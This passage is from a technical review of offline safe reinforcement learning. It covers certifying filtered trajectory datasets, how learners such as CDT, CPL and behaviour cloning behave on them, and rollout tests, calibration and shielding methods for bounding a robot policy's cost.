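that led to the honest solutions still focused on passing the tests. The filter used only the final answer, much as a budget label uses only the total cost, but the model also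 learned from the reasoning before that answer.

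## Training other learners on the filtered data

Haroon and Fleming argue that a developer can train any offline learner on a certified selection, because the certificate describes the data and not the policy. The resulting policy may still be less safe than a behavior-cloned one, because learners differ in which parts of the data they imitate.

### Copying the average or aiming for the top

Suppose the budget is 25 and a selection contains 100 trajectories. Eighty are cautious, each with a return of 10 and a cost of 10, and twenty are fast, each with a return of 20 and a cost of 50. Contamination is 20 per cent, which is within a 25 per cent target. A clone that reproduces the average behaviour has a return of 12 and a cost of 18, so it stays within budget.

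The constrained decision transformer (CDT) trains on the same data, but its input at each step includes the return and cost that remain in the recorded trajectory, along with recent states and actions. To run the policy, the developer replaces the remaining return and cost with a target return and a target cost. If the target return is 20, the closest examples are the twenty fast trajectories, and a policy that copies them has a cost of 50. Adding a target cost of 25 may not help, because no trajectory combines that cost with a return of 20, and the training data doesn't determine which target the policy will miss.

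### Cost targets on the full data

Haroon and Fleming trained CDT on each full pool and ran it with cost targets from the budget down to 5. The table gives the average cost on five tasks.

| Task | Budget | Target of 5 | Target equal to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 20 | 7 | 22 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 10 | 32 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 30 | 36 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 41 | 38 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 100 | 101 |

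Lower targets worked on the velocity and Circle tasks. On all eight Goal and Button tasks, CDT exceeded the budget at every target, and on some of them the target made almost no difference.

Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that a lower cost target cannot produce behaviour that the data never demonstrated. But the pools do contain low-cost behaviour, since cloning only the safe trajectories on CarGoal1 gave an average cost of 9. They may lack behaviour that combines low cost with the high return that CDT also aims for. Another possible reason is that the layouts are random. If an episode had a low cost because of a lucky start, its cost contains little information about how to act, so CDT may learn to ignore the cost target.

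### Retraining CDT on certified selections

For each of the four tasks with certificates at α = 0.25, Haroon and Fleming took three different certified selections and trained CDT three times on each. All 36 policies stayed within budget. The table shows the cost and reward for one selection per task. The last column averages clones from five runs of the full procedure, and the selection can differ between runs.

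| Task | Budget | CDT, full pool | CDT, certified selection | Clone, certified selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 5 / 2,756 | 1 / 2,048 | 3 / 2,104 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1 / 2,712 | 3 / 2,686 | 2 / 2,652 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 37 / 26.1 | 7 / 7.5 | 8 / 8.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 37 / 20.2 | 5 / 5.2 | 9 / 7.5 |

CDT was already safe on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Filtering made it safe on two other tasks, but its reward on both fell by more than 70 per cent, to below the clone's.

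CDT normally includes a data augmentation step that needs trajectories with a wide range of costs, so Haroon and Fleming turned it off for the filtered data. Turning it off does not explain the improvement in safety, because CDT's cost on the full pools was even higher without augmentation, at 52 on CarGoal1 and 47 on PointGoal1. They did not report testing CDT on random selections of the same size, which would have shown how much of the change came from having less data.

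CDT also needs the remaining cost at every step, even on filtered data, so someone without a cost function could not repeat this experiment.

### A looser contamination target

Clones were within budget on 22 of the 24 selections certified at α = 0.40, but CDT was within budget on only 14. Haroon and Fleming also tested contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains a policy directly on clip comparisons, and it was within budget on 17. The results differed greatly between the two families of tasks.

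| Learner | Velocity selections within budget, of 12 | Goal selections within budget, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10 | 12 |
| CPL | 8 | 9 |
| CDT | 11 | 3 |

CDT did slightly better than cloning on the velocity tasks, where it had mostly been safe on the full pool too. Nearly all its failures were on the Goal tasks. CarGoal1 shows the difference between the learners most clearly:

| Contamination | CDT, cost / reward | Clone, cost / reward |
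|---|---|---|
| 29% | 17 / 14.6 | 10 / 9.4 |
| 32% | 19 / 15.5 | 9 / 9.8 |
| 36% | 36 / 23.2 | 9 / 10.5 |

As the selection became more contaminated, CDT's reward rose by more than half and its cost doubled, while the clone's reward and cost hardly changed. This would be expected if the added trajectories included some with high returns and high costs. On PointGoal1, training CDT on loosely filtered data could lead to higher costs than training it on unfiltered data. Its costs were 29, 54 and 46 on the three selections, compared with 37 on the full pool.

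Factors other than contamination also seem to affect cost. On PointGoal2, CDT's cost was 27 at 26 per cent contamination, 14 at 32 per cent and 33 at 37 per cent. On PointGoal1, moving from a selection with 24 per cent contamination to one with 28 per cent raised the cost from 7 to 29 and the reward from 2.6 to 19.3, which are large increases for a difference of four percentage points. Looser selections are generally larger as well as more contaminated, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Haroon and Fleming treat these results as a practical reason to prefer α = 0.25 for learners that aim for high returns. The Goal tasks support that advice, but the value comes from a few simulated tasks and may not suit other data.

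### Learning directly from comparisons

CPL uses the same kind of model as the safety value, but it bases a clip's strength on how probable the clip's actions are under the policy. Training therefore makes the safer clip's actions more likely relative to the other clip's. Trained on the full pools with the same 1,000 comparisons as the safety value, CPL met the budget on four of the fifteen tasks. Using the comparisons to choose training data worked much better than using them to train the policy.

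On the certified selections at α = 0.25, CPL stayed within budget in 28 of 36 runs. All eight failures were on Walker2d, where CPL's average cost was 17 on the full pool, below the budget of 20, but between 35 and 63 on the three certified selections. Haroon and Fleming attribute the failures to the loss of data, since those selections are about a fifth the size of the pool. The clones did not have this problem on Walker2d, so the amount of data a selection must keep also depends on the learner.

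The CPL test also needed more labels. Almost none of the original pairs had both clips inside a selection, so Haroon and Fleming drew another 1,000 comparisons from each selection. With a human labeller, that would nearly double the 1,200 judgments the full procedure already requires.

### When the learner is at fault

CarRun, a BulletSafetyGym task with a budget of 10, is the exception to CDT's record on certified data. When trained on the full pool and given a cost target of 10, CDT had an average cost of 11.8. On a certified selection with 14 per cent contamination, all three runs exceeded the budget, with costs from 11.4 to 19.6. Haroon and Fleming later lost that selection and produced another, with 98 trajectories and 5 per cent contamination. One of three runs on the new selection still exceeded the budget, with a cost of 11.1.

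Cloning the whole CarRun pool produces a safe policy, with an average cost below 1, so Haroon and Fleming conclude that CDT itself causes the violations and that cleaner data cannot fully prevent them. Lowering the cost target to 5 reduced the average cost of CDT trained on the full pool to 8.9, without changing its reward. A developer in this position should adjust the learner before collecting labels for a stricter filter.

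### Changing what the cost target means

Su and colleagues, whose Boundary-to-Region method also deletes unsafe trajectories, identify a more general problem with CDT's cost target. CDT treats the cost budget as a value to match, like the return target, even though the budget is a limit and any cost below it is acceptable. With a cost target of 25, it relies mainly on trajectories that cost about 25, which may be rare, and makes little use of safe trajectories that cost 5 or 10.

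Their remedy is to change the remaining cost shown to the model. For a trajectory with total cost C and budget b, the new value at step t is

new remaining cost = recorded remaining cost + (b − C)

Suppose a trajectory has a budget of 25 and a total cost of 10, and its remaining cost is 10 at the start, 4 halfway through and 0 at the end. Adding the unused 15 to each value gives 25, 19 and 15. Every safe trajectory shifted this way starts at 25, so when the developer sets the target to 25, the model can draw on all of them. The recorded actions and returns stay the same.

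Su and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on nine tasks. Without the shift, cost rose on nearly all of them and often exceeded the limit, including on BallRun, CarCircle and Ant, while reward stayed the same. Without the filter, cost also rose and results varied more between runs. The version without the shift is useful for judging Haroon and Fleming's experiment because it trains a similar model on data with no unsafe trajectories. Its failures show that removing every unsafe trajectory does not make this kind of learner safe on every task. Haroon and Fleming's 36 successes may therefore depend partly on which four tasks had certificates.

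The full method averaged a normalised reward of 0.42 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, compared with 0.34 for BC-Safe, and the two had almost the same cost. It exceeded the cost limit on both CarCircle tasks and on AntCircle. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to data in which high rewards nearly always come with high costs.

### Favouring high returns within a selection

A developer can also seek more reward without changing the learner, by giving the clone more examples of high-return trajectories. Haroon and Fleming tried two ways of doing this. One keeps only the half of the selection with the highest returns. The other resamples the selection, drawing each trajectory with probability proportional to

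exp(z), with z limited to the range from −κ to κ

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the trajectory's return exceeds the selection's average. A larger κ allows a stronger preference. With κ = 1, the weights run from 0.37 to 2.72, so the training data can include one trajectory up to 7.4 times as often as another.

If the unsafe trajectories have the highest returns, resampling raises contamination. In the worst case, every unsafe trajectory gets the largest weight and every safe one the smallest. If contamination was at most α before, it is now at most

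e^(2κ)α / (e^(2κ)α + 1 − α)

For α = 0.25, the selection starts with at most one unsafe trajectory for every three safe ones. Weighting with κ = 1 can multiply this ratio by 7.4, which raises contamination to 71 per cent. With κ = 2, contamination can reach 95 per cent. Limiting it to 40 per cent would require a κ of about 0.35, which gives the highest-return trajectories only twice the weight of the lowest. Keeping the top half instead can at most double contamination, to 50 per cent.

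For κ = 2, Haroon and Fleming estimate that certifying the resampled data directly would take about 6,700 labels, more than the number of trajectories in any of their fifteen main pools. So in practice, the developer has to rely on tests of the policy.

These tests went better than the bound suggests. Haroon and Fleming tried κ = 1, 2 and 3 and the top-half rule on thirteen certified selections, three for each of the four main tasks and one for CarRun. Ten of the selections actually met the 25 per cent target, and applying the four rules to each of those gave 40 combinations, of which 39 were within budget. The exception was the top half of the CarRun selection, which left only 49 trajectories. One of its three runs had a cost of 30, which raised the average to 10.7 against a budget of 10.

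The other three selections had false certificates, but eleven of their twelve combinations still stayed within budget. The exception came from a HalfCheetah selection with 34 per cent contamination, where the average cost rose from 7 to 16 to 25 as κ increased from 1 to 3, exceeding the budget of 20 at the last value.

Haroon and Fleming recommend favouring high returns only when a selection has a certificate. Hopper's result supports this, since its selection had no certificate and keeping only the half with the highest returns raised the clone's cost from 3 to 82. But the HalfCheetah selection that failed at κ = 3 did have a certificate, so the rule makes such failures less common without preventing all of them.

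The gain in reward was also small. With κ = 2, reward rose from 2,104 to 2,271 on HalfCheetah, barely changed on Walker2d and CarGoal1, and fell from 7.5 to 5.3 on PointGoal1. The filter has usually already removed many high-return trajectories, so resampling has few left to draw from.

### Unsafe trajectories as bad examples

All the approaches above discard the unsafe trajectories they can identify. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use them to teach the policy what to avoid. Their method, TraC, works as follows:

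1. Put the safe trajectories with the highest returns in a desirable set. Put all the unsafe trajectories, and optionally the safe ones with the lowest returns, in an undesirable set.
2. Clone the whole pool to get a reference policy, π_ref.
3. Score each trajectory by how much more likely the new policy π makes its actions than the reference policy does:

   score(τ) = k Σ γᵗ log [π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)]

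   where γ gives later steps slightly less weight and k sets the scale.
4. Convert the score to a probability that the trajectory is desirable, and train π so that these probabilities match the two sets.

A simpler method would be to clone the desirable set while lowering the probability of every action in the undesirable set. This can make training unstable, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it. In TraC, the loss for an undesirable trajectory flattens near zero once the policy is unlikely enough to produce it.

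Gong and colleagues compared training on the desirable set, the undesirable set, and both together on three tasks. Training on only the undesirable set gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because the policy had no examples of what to do instead. The desirable set alone gave high rewards at fairly low costs, which was most of the benefit, though using both sets gave the best results.

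In all three DSRL task suites, TraC earned a higher average normalised reward than BC-Safe: 0.40 against 0.34 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.61 against 0.52 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.53 against 0.18 in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Its average cost was within the limit in each suite. The higher reward may not be due to the unsafe data, because TraC also favours high-return trajectories among the safe ones, which BC-Safe does not. TraC can be less safe than BC-Safe. In Su and colleagues' comparison, its cost was 2.5 times the limit on HalfCheetah and 3.2 times on Swimmer, against 0.5 and 1.1 for BC-Safe.

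### Learning about danger without violations

Removing unsafe data also makes it harder for methods that estimate risk to learn which states lead to violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe states that are safe now but will lead to a violation whatever the agent does next. For example, a robot may be moving too fast towards a wall to stop. If an operator steps in before every collision, the log contains many such states but no collisions, so nothing in it shows a learner that these states are dangerous.

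Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10. Cloning produced no safe policies, and CDT produced a safe policy on one task. FISOR, which estimates the states from which a policy can stay safe, also produced no safe policies.

Xue and colleagues probably removed unsafe steps rather than whole trajectories, which would explain why these results seem to contradict the success of BC-Safe. On PointGoal2, their clone had an average cost of about 81. Haroon and Fleming's clones had costs of 77 when trained on the whole pool, 81 on safe segments and 21 on safe trajectories. The failures therefore look more like those of segment filtering, which keeps the approach to a hazard and deletes the collision.

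Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, creates the missing violations in simulation:

1. Train a model of the environment on the recorded data.
2. Give a language model a written description of the safety rule and have it write a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. Check the function against the safe data and up to 100 unsafe examples, and ask for a revision if it fails.
3. Start from recorded states and use the environment model to simulate a few steps ahead. Keep the simulated paths that contain a violation.
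4. Use these paths, with the recorded data, to estimate which states lead to violations. An existing method such as FISOR then uses the estimates to train a policy.

With PROCO, FISOR was safe on 15 of the 17 tasks. Its average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, which means much of the safety came from doing less of the task. PROCO also made one other method safe on 12 tasks, up from 1, and another safe on 8, up from 2.

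As Xue and colleagues then put the unsafe data back in stages, the cost of the policies trained with PROCO rose moderately, probably because the part of training that imitates recorded actions had more unsafe actions to copy. FISOR without PROCO was much less safe when violations were scarce. With all the unsafe data restored, it earned more reward than the PROCO version but had a higher cost.

Unsafe trajectories can therefore help a learner estimate risk even when it should not imitate them. A developer who filters a pool for cloning has good reason to keep the rejected trajectories, since a method like FISOR could use them to learn where the unsafe region begins. Haroon and Fleming tested certified selections only with cloning, CDT and CPL, so it is unclear whether training on such selections would make a learner that depends on seeing violations safer or less safe.

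## What the guarantees cover, and testing the policy itself

A certificate covers one selection of trajectories from one pool, regardless of which learner a developer then trains on that selection. Several common practices can invalidate the certificate, and on some tasks most of the certificates the procedure issues are wrong. Even a correct certificate gives no useful bound on the trained policy's cost, so developers need to test the policy separately.

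### Conditions for a valid certificate

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The pool is fixed.
- The user settles the scores and the list of cut-offs before drawing the labelled sample.
- The user draws that sample uniformly at random from the whole pool.
- The budget labels are correct.

The trajectories don't have to be independent, because the certificate concerns only the 2,000 trajectories already in the pool. Each is either safe or unsafe, and all the randomness comes from the draw of the 200 to label. The test therefore remains exact even if one operator recorded 500 of the pool's trajectories and made the same mistakes in all of them. A forecast about future episodes would have to allow for this, because 500 similar trajectories contain less information than 500 unrelated ones.

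For the same reason, the certificate does not cover trajectories that arrive later. Suppose a certified selection of 300 trajectories contains 75 unsafe ones, exactly the 25 per cent target. If the next month's log adds 100 trajectories that score above the cut-off, and 60 of them are unsafe, the merged selection has 135 unsafe trajectories out of 400, or 34 per cent. The user could instead certify the new log as a separate pool. If both certificates are correct, the merged selection also meets the target, but the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20 per cent.

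Repeating the test until a selection passes also breaks the guarantee. The earlier selection with 76 unsafe trajectories out of 300 passes a single test 8 per cent of the time, but if it is tested on ten independent samples, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. Retraining the score after a refusal and testing it on the same labels counts as another attempt, even if the labels played no part in the retraining. Haroon and Fleming claim the 10 per cent limit only for a single run of the procedure, not jointly across tasks or training runs.

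Labellers can also bias a random sample by skipping trajectories that are hard to judge, since those may be unsafe more often than the rest. Counting every skipped trajectory as unsafe preserves the guarantee but makes a certificate harder to get.

### When labellers miss violations

Suppose labellers miss 20 per cent of the unsafe trajectories and make no other errors. A selection that appears to be 25 per cent unsafe is then really 0.25/0.8, or about 31 per cent, unsafe. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the new labels have the same bias.

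False certificates also become more common. If labellers would recognise only 61 of the 76 unsafe trajectories in the example, the selection's chance of passing rises from 8 per cent to about 23 per cent, more than twice the limit the user chose.

A user who knows the miss rate can correct for it by lowering the target. To keep true contamination at or below 25 per cent when labellers miss a fifth of violations, the test should use a target of 20 per cent. Experts could estimate the miss rate by rechecking some of the episodes that labellers passed. They should focus on high-scoring episodes, because violations there may be brief or subtle, and labellers may miss the same ones that the score fails to flag. If labellers missed half of them, a measured contamination of 25 per cent would correspond to a true level of 50 per cent.

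False alarms have the opposite effect. If labellers miss a fifth of the unsafe episodes but also reject 5 per cent of the safe ones, an apparent rate of 25 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 27 per cent. Haroon and Fleming added errors only to the clip comparisons and left the budget labels exact, so their noise tests don't show how the certificate performs when the budget labels contain errors.

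### How often an issued certificate is wrong

The 10 per cent limit applies to all runs of the procedure, including those that end in a refusal. A user who has received a certificate needs to know instead what share of issued certificates are false. Haroon and Fleming measured both figures with 6,000 simulated samples of 200 labels per task.

| Task | Samples that give a certificate | Samples that give a false certificate | Certificates that are false |
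|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | Under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 produced similar numbers of false certificates, about 260 and 283, but PointGoal1 also produced more than 3,600 correct ones, while PointGoal2 produced none. PointGoal2's selections exceed the target, so they are certified only when the labelled sample happens to look much cleaner than the selection.

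The two kinds of error are linked by a simple bound:

P(false | issued) = P(issued and false) / P(issued) ≤ δ / P(issued)

If 65 per cent of samples lead to a certificate, at most 0.1/0.65, or about 15 per cent, of the certificates are false. If only 5 per cent do, the bound is 0.1/0.05, or 200 per cent, so every certificate could be false.

In practice, the user has only the estimated certification rate mentioned earlier. Haroon and Fleming calculate the bound from it in three steps:

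1. Count the labelled trajectories above the strictest cut-off, m, and the unsafe ones among them, k.
2. Draw 200 plausible values for the selection's contamination from a Beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and m − k + ½.
3. Convert each value into a certification rate with the exact formula, and divide δ by a rate near the low end, the one that a tenth of the values fall below.

With 4 unsafe trajectories among 30, the plausible contamination rates centre on about 14 per cent, but a tenth of them are above 23 per cent. At 23 per cent contamination, only about one sample in eight would lead to a certificate, so the bound on the chance that a certificate is wrong is roughly 0.8. The bound is therefore very weak for a certificate that only just passes.

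The bound can also be too low. Across 20 tasks with three training runs each, 40 of the 60 runs produced at least one certificate. The bound held in all 24 runs where at least a tenth of samples led to a certificate, but in only one of the other 16. On PointGoal2, the bound averaged 65 per cent, although every certificate was false. Where the bound failed, the estimated certification rate was 3 to 13 times too high.

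Haroon and Fleming advise users to treat the certification rate as a sign of how far to trust a certificate, but users see only the estimate. Calculating the probability that the certified selection exceeds the target directly from the labels works even worse. The calculated probability averaged 4 per cent, while the true rate was 43 per cent.

Labelling another 50 trajectories drawn at random from the certified selection would be a safer check, though they did not test it. The luck that produced the certificate would not affect the new sample. If 30 per cent of the selection were unsafe, the sample would contain about 15 unsafe trajectories.

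### From clean data to the policy's cost

Contamination does not measure how far an episode exceeds the budget, so limiting it barely limits even the average cost of the selected trajectories. With a budget of 25 and a maximum episode cost of 1,000, a selection that meets a 25 per cent contamination target could have an average cost as high as 269.

Haroon and Fleming therefore tried a version of the certificate that tests whether the selection's mean cost is within budget. This version needs each labelled episode's total cost instead of a yes-or-no answer. It issued certificates only on PointGoal1, for 5 to 8 per cent of samples of 200, and none was false. A few very high-cost episodes can raise the mean sharply, and a small sample can easily miss them.

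Even a certified average would leave the error from cloning. The earlier bound on copying mistakes has a version for cost:

J(π) ≤ J(π_S) + 2T²c_max ε

where J(π) is the clone's expected cost and J(π_S) is the expected cost of the behaviour in the selection. T is the number of steps, c_max is the highest step cost, and ε is the average distance between the clone's action probabilities and those in the data. The square appears because the clone can err at any of T steps, and each error can affect up to T later steps.

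For T = 1,000, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the added term is 2,000, twice the highest possible cost. It falls below 5 only if ε is under 2.5 in a million. Haroon and Fleming say the bound is far too loose to certify a policy. Its main use is to separate the cost of the data from the copying error.

### When copying errors need not grow

Later theory shows that errors don't always compound this badly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews two results. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the training loss can remove the harmful dependence on episode length when states and actions are discrete. But Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

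The two settings measure copying error differently. If an expert always steers at 10.0 degrees and a clone always steers at 10.1, their action probabilities don't overlap, so ε takes its maximum value of 1. The bound is then useless even though the clone is nearly perfect. Measuring the distance between the actions is more natural for a robot, but in an unstable system a small difference in steering can grow at every step. The DSRL robots have continuous actions, so the discouraging result is more relevant, although it describes the worst case and many real systems correct small errors.

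Errors may also grow because the clone cannot represent the behaviour it copies, a problem called misspecification. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that its clone's losses depended strongly on episode length, whereas earlier work on similar tasks, using clones that could represent the expert, found little dependence. The paper suggests that misspecification may be the more basic cause. This could matter for filtered pools because they mix trajectories from many policies that the clone can't tell apart. A less varied selection might be easier to copy, but contamination does not measure variety.

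Some changes to the policy can help without cleaner data. One is action chunking, where a policy commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where a standard cloning error can grow as 2^H over H steps, and proves that predicting actions from past states reduces the growth. A policy that chooses one action at a time from a delayed state gets the same benefit, so the benefit doesn't require making fewer decisions, which was the earlier explanation. Haroon and Fleming did not test either approach.

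Other remedies need more data. DAgger, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), runs the policy, asks an expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, and retrains the policy on those actions. This directly addresses unfamiliar states, but it requires running a half-trained policy, which offline learning is meant to avoid. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes a policy that can stop partway through an episode when the environment has changed. The policy learns when to stop from unlabelled trajectories recorded in the new environment. This approach is better suited to a warehouse robot that can halt safely than to an aircraft.

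### Testing the policy on new episodes

Running the finished policy avoids the need for the imitation bound. The clone is fixed once training ends, so if its test episodes start from independent random states, the number over budget follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method, which gave a lower bound on the safe fraction earlier, can then give an upper limit on the clone's chance of exceeding the budget. With 100 episodes, the 90 per cent upper limit is 2.3 per cent if none is over budget and about 15 per cent if ten are.

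Haroon and Fleming applied this to the 100 test episodes they had already run for each clone. The table gives the upper limits.

| Task | Cloning the whole pool | BC-Safe | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100.0% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| PointGoal1 | 63.7% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 86.0% | 35.0% | 31.8% |
| Swimmer | 81.5% | 48.6% | 42.7% |
| PointCircle2 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 86.7% |
| All fifteen tasks | 62.7% | 24.3% | 22.4% |

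Filtering cut the overall limit by nearly two thirds. But that limit averages over very different tasks, so it is of little use to someone deploying a robot for one of them. Each task's figure for BC-Safe and the full procedure also combines five clones, so it describes a clone picked at random from the five. A developer who picks the clone with the best result should test it again on new episodes, because that result may have been lucky.

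The usual safety constraint limits average cost, which yes-or-no results cannot measure. Haroon and Fleming therefore took the costs from their longer test, with 2,000 episodes for each of the full procedure's 75 clones, and applied a bound published by Maurer and Pontil. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average is at most

x̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where x̄ and V are the mean and variance of the observed costs, n is the number of episodes and R is the highest possible cost. They set R to 1,000 in advance, because the largest cost in a sample may be well below the true maximum. For δ = 0.1, the last term is 71 with 100 episodes and 3.5 with 2,000. A test of 100 episodes therefore could not confirm a budget of 25 even if every episode had a cost of zero.

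On ten of the fifteen tasks, the bound was within budget for all five clones. Two more tasks had average costs within budget but failed this stricter test. CarButton2 had a bound of 26.1 against a budget of 25, and PointCircle1 failed because of the two unsafe clones mentioned earlier. The other three tasks had average costs over budget.

Such tests could cause many violations on a real robot. If a fifth of episodes exceed the budget, 2,000 episodes would include about 400 violations. Running a short trial first can catch the worst policies. Of the fifteen clones that failed, eight exceeded the budget in at least half their episodes, so ten episodes would probably have been enough to identify those eight.

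The limits also assume the test conditions match those of actual use. Haroon and Fleming tested the clones in the simulated tasks the data came from. If a warehouse rearranges its shelves or a robot's brakes wear out, the old results no longer apply. Unlike the data certificate, each test result applies to a single policy, so every retrained clone needs new tests.

### Guarantees attached to a policy

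Other methods try to guarantee a policy's behaviour from recorded data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. It estimates a new policy's return without running it, and accepts the policy only if a lower confidence limit on the return is high enough. To do this, it weights each recorded return by

w(τ) = Π π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)

where the product covers every step of the trajectory. The user has to know the recorded policy's action probabilities, and long episodes make the estimate unstable. If the new policy is just 1 per cent more likely to take each recorded action, the weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000, so a handful of trajectories can dominate the result.

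Safe policy improvement aims for a new policy that, with high probability, performs at least nearly as well as an existing baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes a practical version that copies the baseline's probability for any action with too few records. The researchers point out that "safe" means only that performance is unlikely to fall, and that the method assumes the baseline is safe. The policies that produced the DSRL pools often went over budget, so they fit this assumption poorly. A filtered clone that has passed rollout tests would be a better baseline.

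#### Conformal calibration in SafeFQL

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, attach a guarantee to the states from which a policy starts. Their method, SafeFQL, works as follows:

1. Learn a safety value that reflects the worst state expected in the future. Its training target is the larger of ℓ(x), which is positive when state x is unsafe, and the discounted value of the next state. A negative value predicts that the policy can avoid every unsafe state.
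2. Train the policy to seek reward where it is predicted to be safe, and only to reduce the danger elsewhere.
3. Draw N states whose safety value is below a threshold, and find out whether the policy enters an unsafe state from each one.
4. If k of them lead to a violation, find the smallest ε for which

   Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to i = k

   With confidence 1 − β, the policy is safe from at least a share 1 − ε of the states below the threshold.

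The formula in step 4 is the same as the Clopper–Pearson calculation. SafeFQL's calibration is therefore a rollout test that starts only from states classified as safe by the safety value. If rollouts from 300 such states produce no violations, the user can be 95 per cent confident that the policy stays safe when started from at least 99 per cent of such states.

The guarantee requires independent draws from this set, a fixed policy, and the policy's true outcome from each state. Other policies produced the recorded data, so it can't supply these outcomes, and the user needs a simulator or real trials. The guarantee covers whether any violation occurs, not an episode's total cost.

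The published theorem has two weaknesses. Its final line limits how often the learned safety value is negative, which is almost automatic for states chosen for having a low value. The useful result is an earlier step in the proof, which concerns the policy's actual outcomes. The theorem also treats the threshold as fixed, but the algorithm chooses it using the sampled outcomes. Haroon and Fleming avoid this problem by fixing their cut-offs in advance.

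In Tayal and colleagues' experiments, calibration changed the threshold in only two of six environments, Hopper and Walker2d. SafeFQL had the lowest cost of the methods they compared on all five velocity tasks, including Swimmer, where Haroon and Fleming's clones were unsafe. However, it learns from how far the robot is above or below the speed limit at every step, which is much more information than comparisons and budget labels provide.

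#### Shielding from a fixed dataset

A shield blocks actions that are too likely to lead to harm. Normally this requires a known model of the environment. Galesloot and colleagues build one from the dataset:

1. For each state and action, estimate the probability of every possible next state from the recorded counts.
2. Put an interval around each probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.
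3. Assume the worst probabilities within those intervals, and compute the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state after each action.
4. Block the action if the chance of failure is at or above a threshold θ, then improve the policy using only the remaining actions.

The intervals can be wide. If the user divides δ = 0.1 over 1,000 possible transitions, an action with 100 records has a margin of 22 percentage points on each side. With 10,000 records, the margin is about 2 points.

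The method also needs a finite set of states, a list of the unsafe ones, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. The threshold must leave at least one permitted action in every state. The four test environments included a grid of frozen squares with holes and a maze with two ghosts, where these conditions are easy to meet. A robot with continuous position and speed would need a much coarser description of its surroundings.

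The shield greatly improved results when data were scarce. In the maze, at every dataset size, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run.

The risk over a whole episode can exceed θ even when the guarantee holds. The shield checks each action's future risk on the assumption that the policy will act as safely as possible afterwards, and it doesn't count risks already taken. With θ = 0.2, in each of five successive states it could allow an action with almost a 20 per cent chance of failure. A policy that took all five actions would fail about 67 per cent of the time. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

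In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger property for a related shield. It permits all the policies that are safe in a model with uncertain probabilities, and no others. The result still depends on the model containing the true environment, which they can establish from samples only with high probability.

The table compares what each method limits and what it needs.

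| Method | What it limits | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Data certificate | Share of unsafe trajectories in a selection | Fixed pool, random sample, correct budget labels |
| Rollout tests | Chance of exceeding the budget, or average cost | New episodes under the conditions of use |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Chance that a new policy's return is too low | Known action probabilities and enough similar behaviour in the data |
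| SafeFQL's calibration | Share of low-risk starting states that lead to a violation | Independent states and the policy's true outcome from each |
| Shielding from a dataset | Future risk of each permitted action | Finite states, known unsafe states, known possible transitions |

A developer can also correct a policy while it runs. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) describes a filter that predicts the paths of nearby people or robots and uses past prediction errors to put a margin around each path. A second network then adjusts the original policy's actions to stay outside the margins. In simulation, this reduced one controller's collisions by 80 per cent. The margins are valid only if the past paths are independent samples of the same behaviour and the other agents don't react to the robot, so a pedestrian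 who steps aside for it breaks the assumption. The second network also learns to stay outside the margins only approximately, so the guarantee on the predictions doesn't fully apply to the robot's movements.
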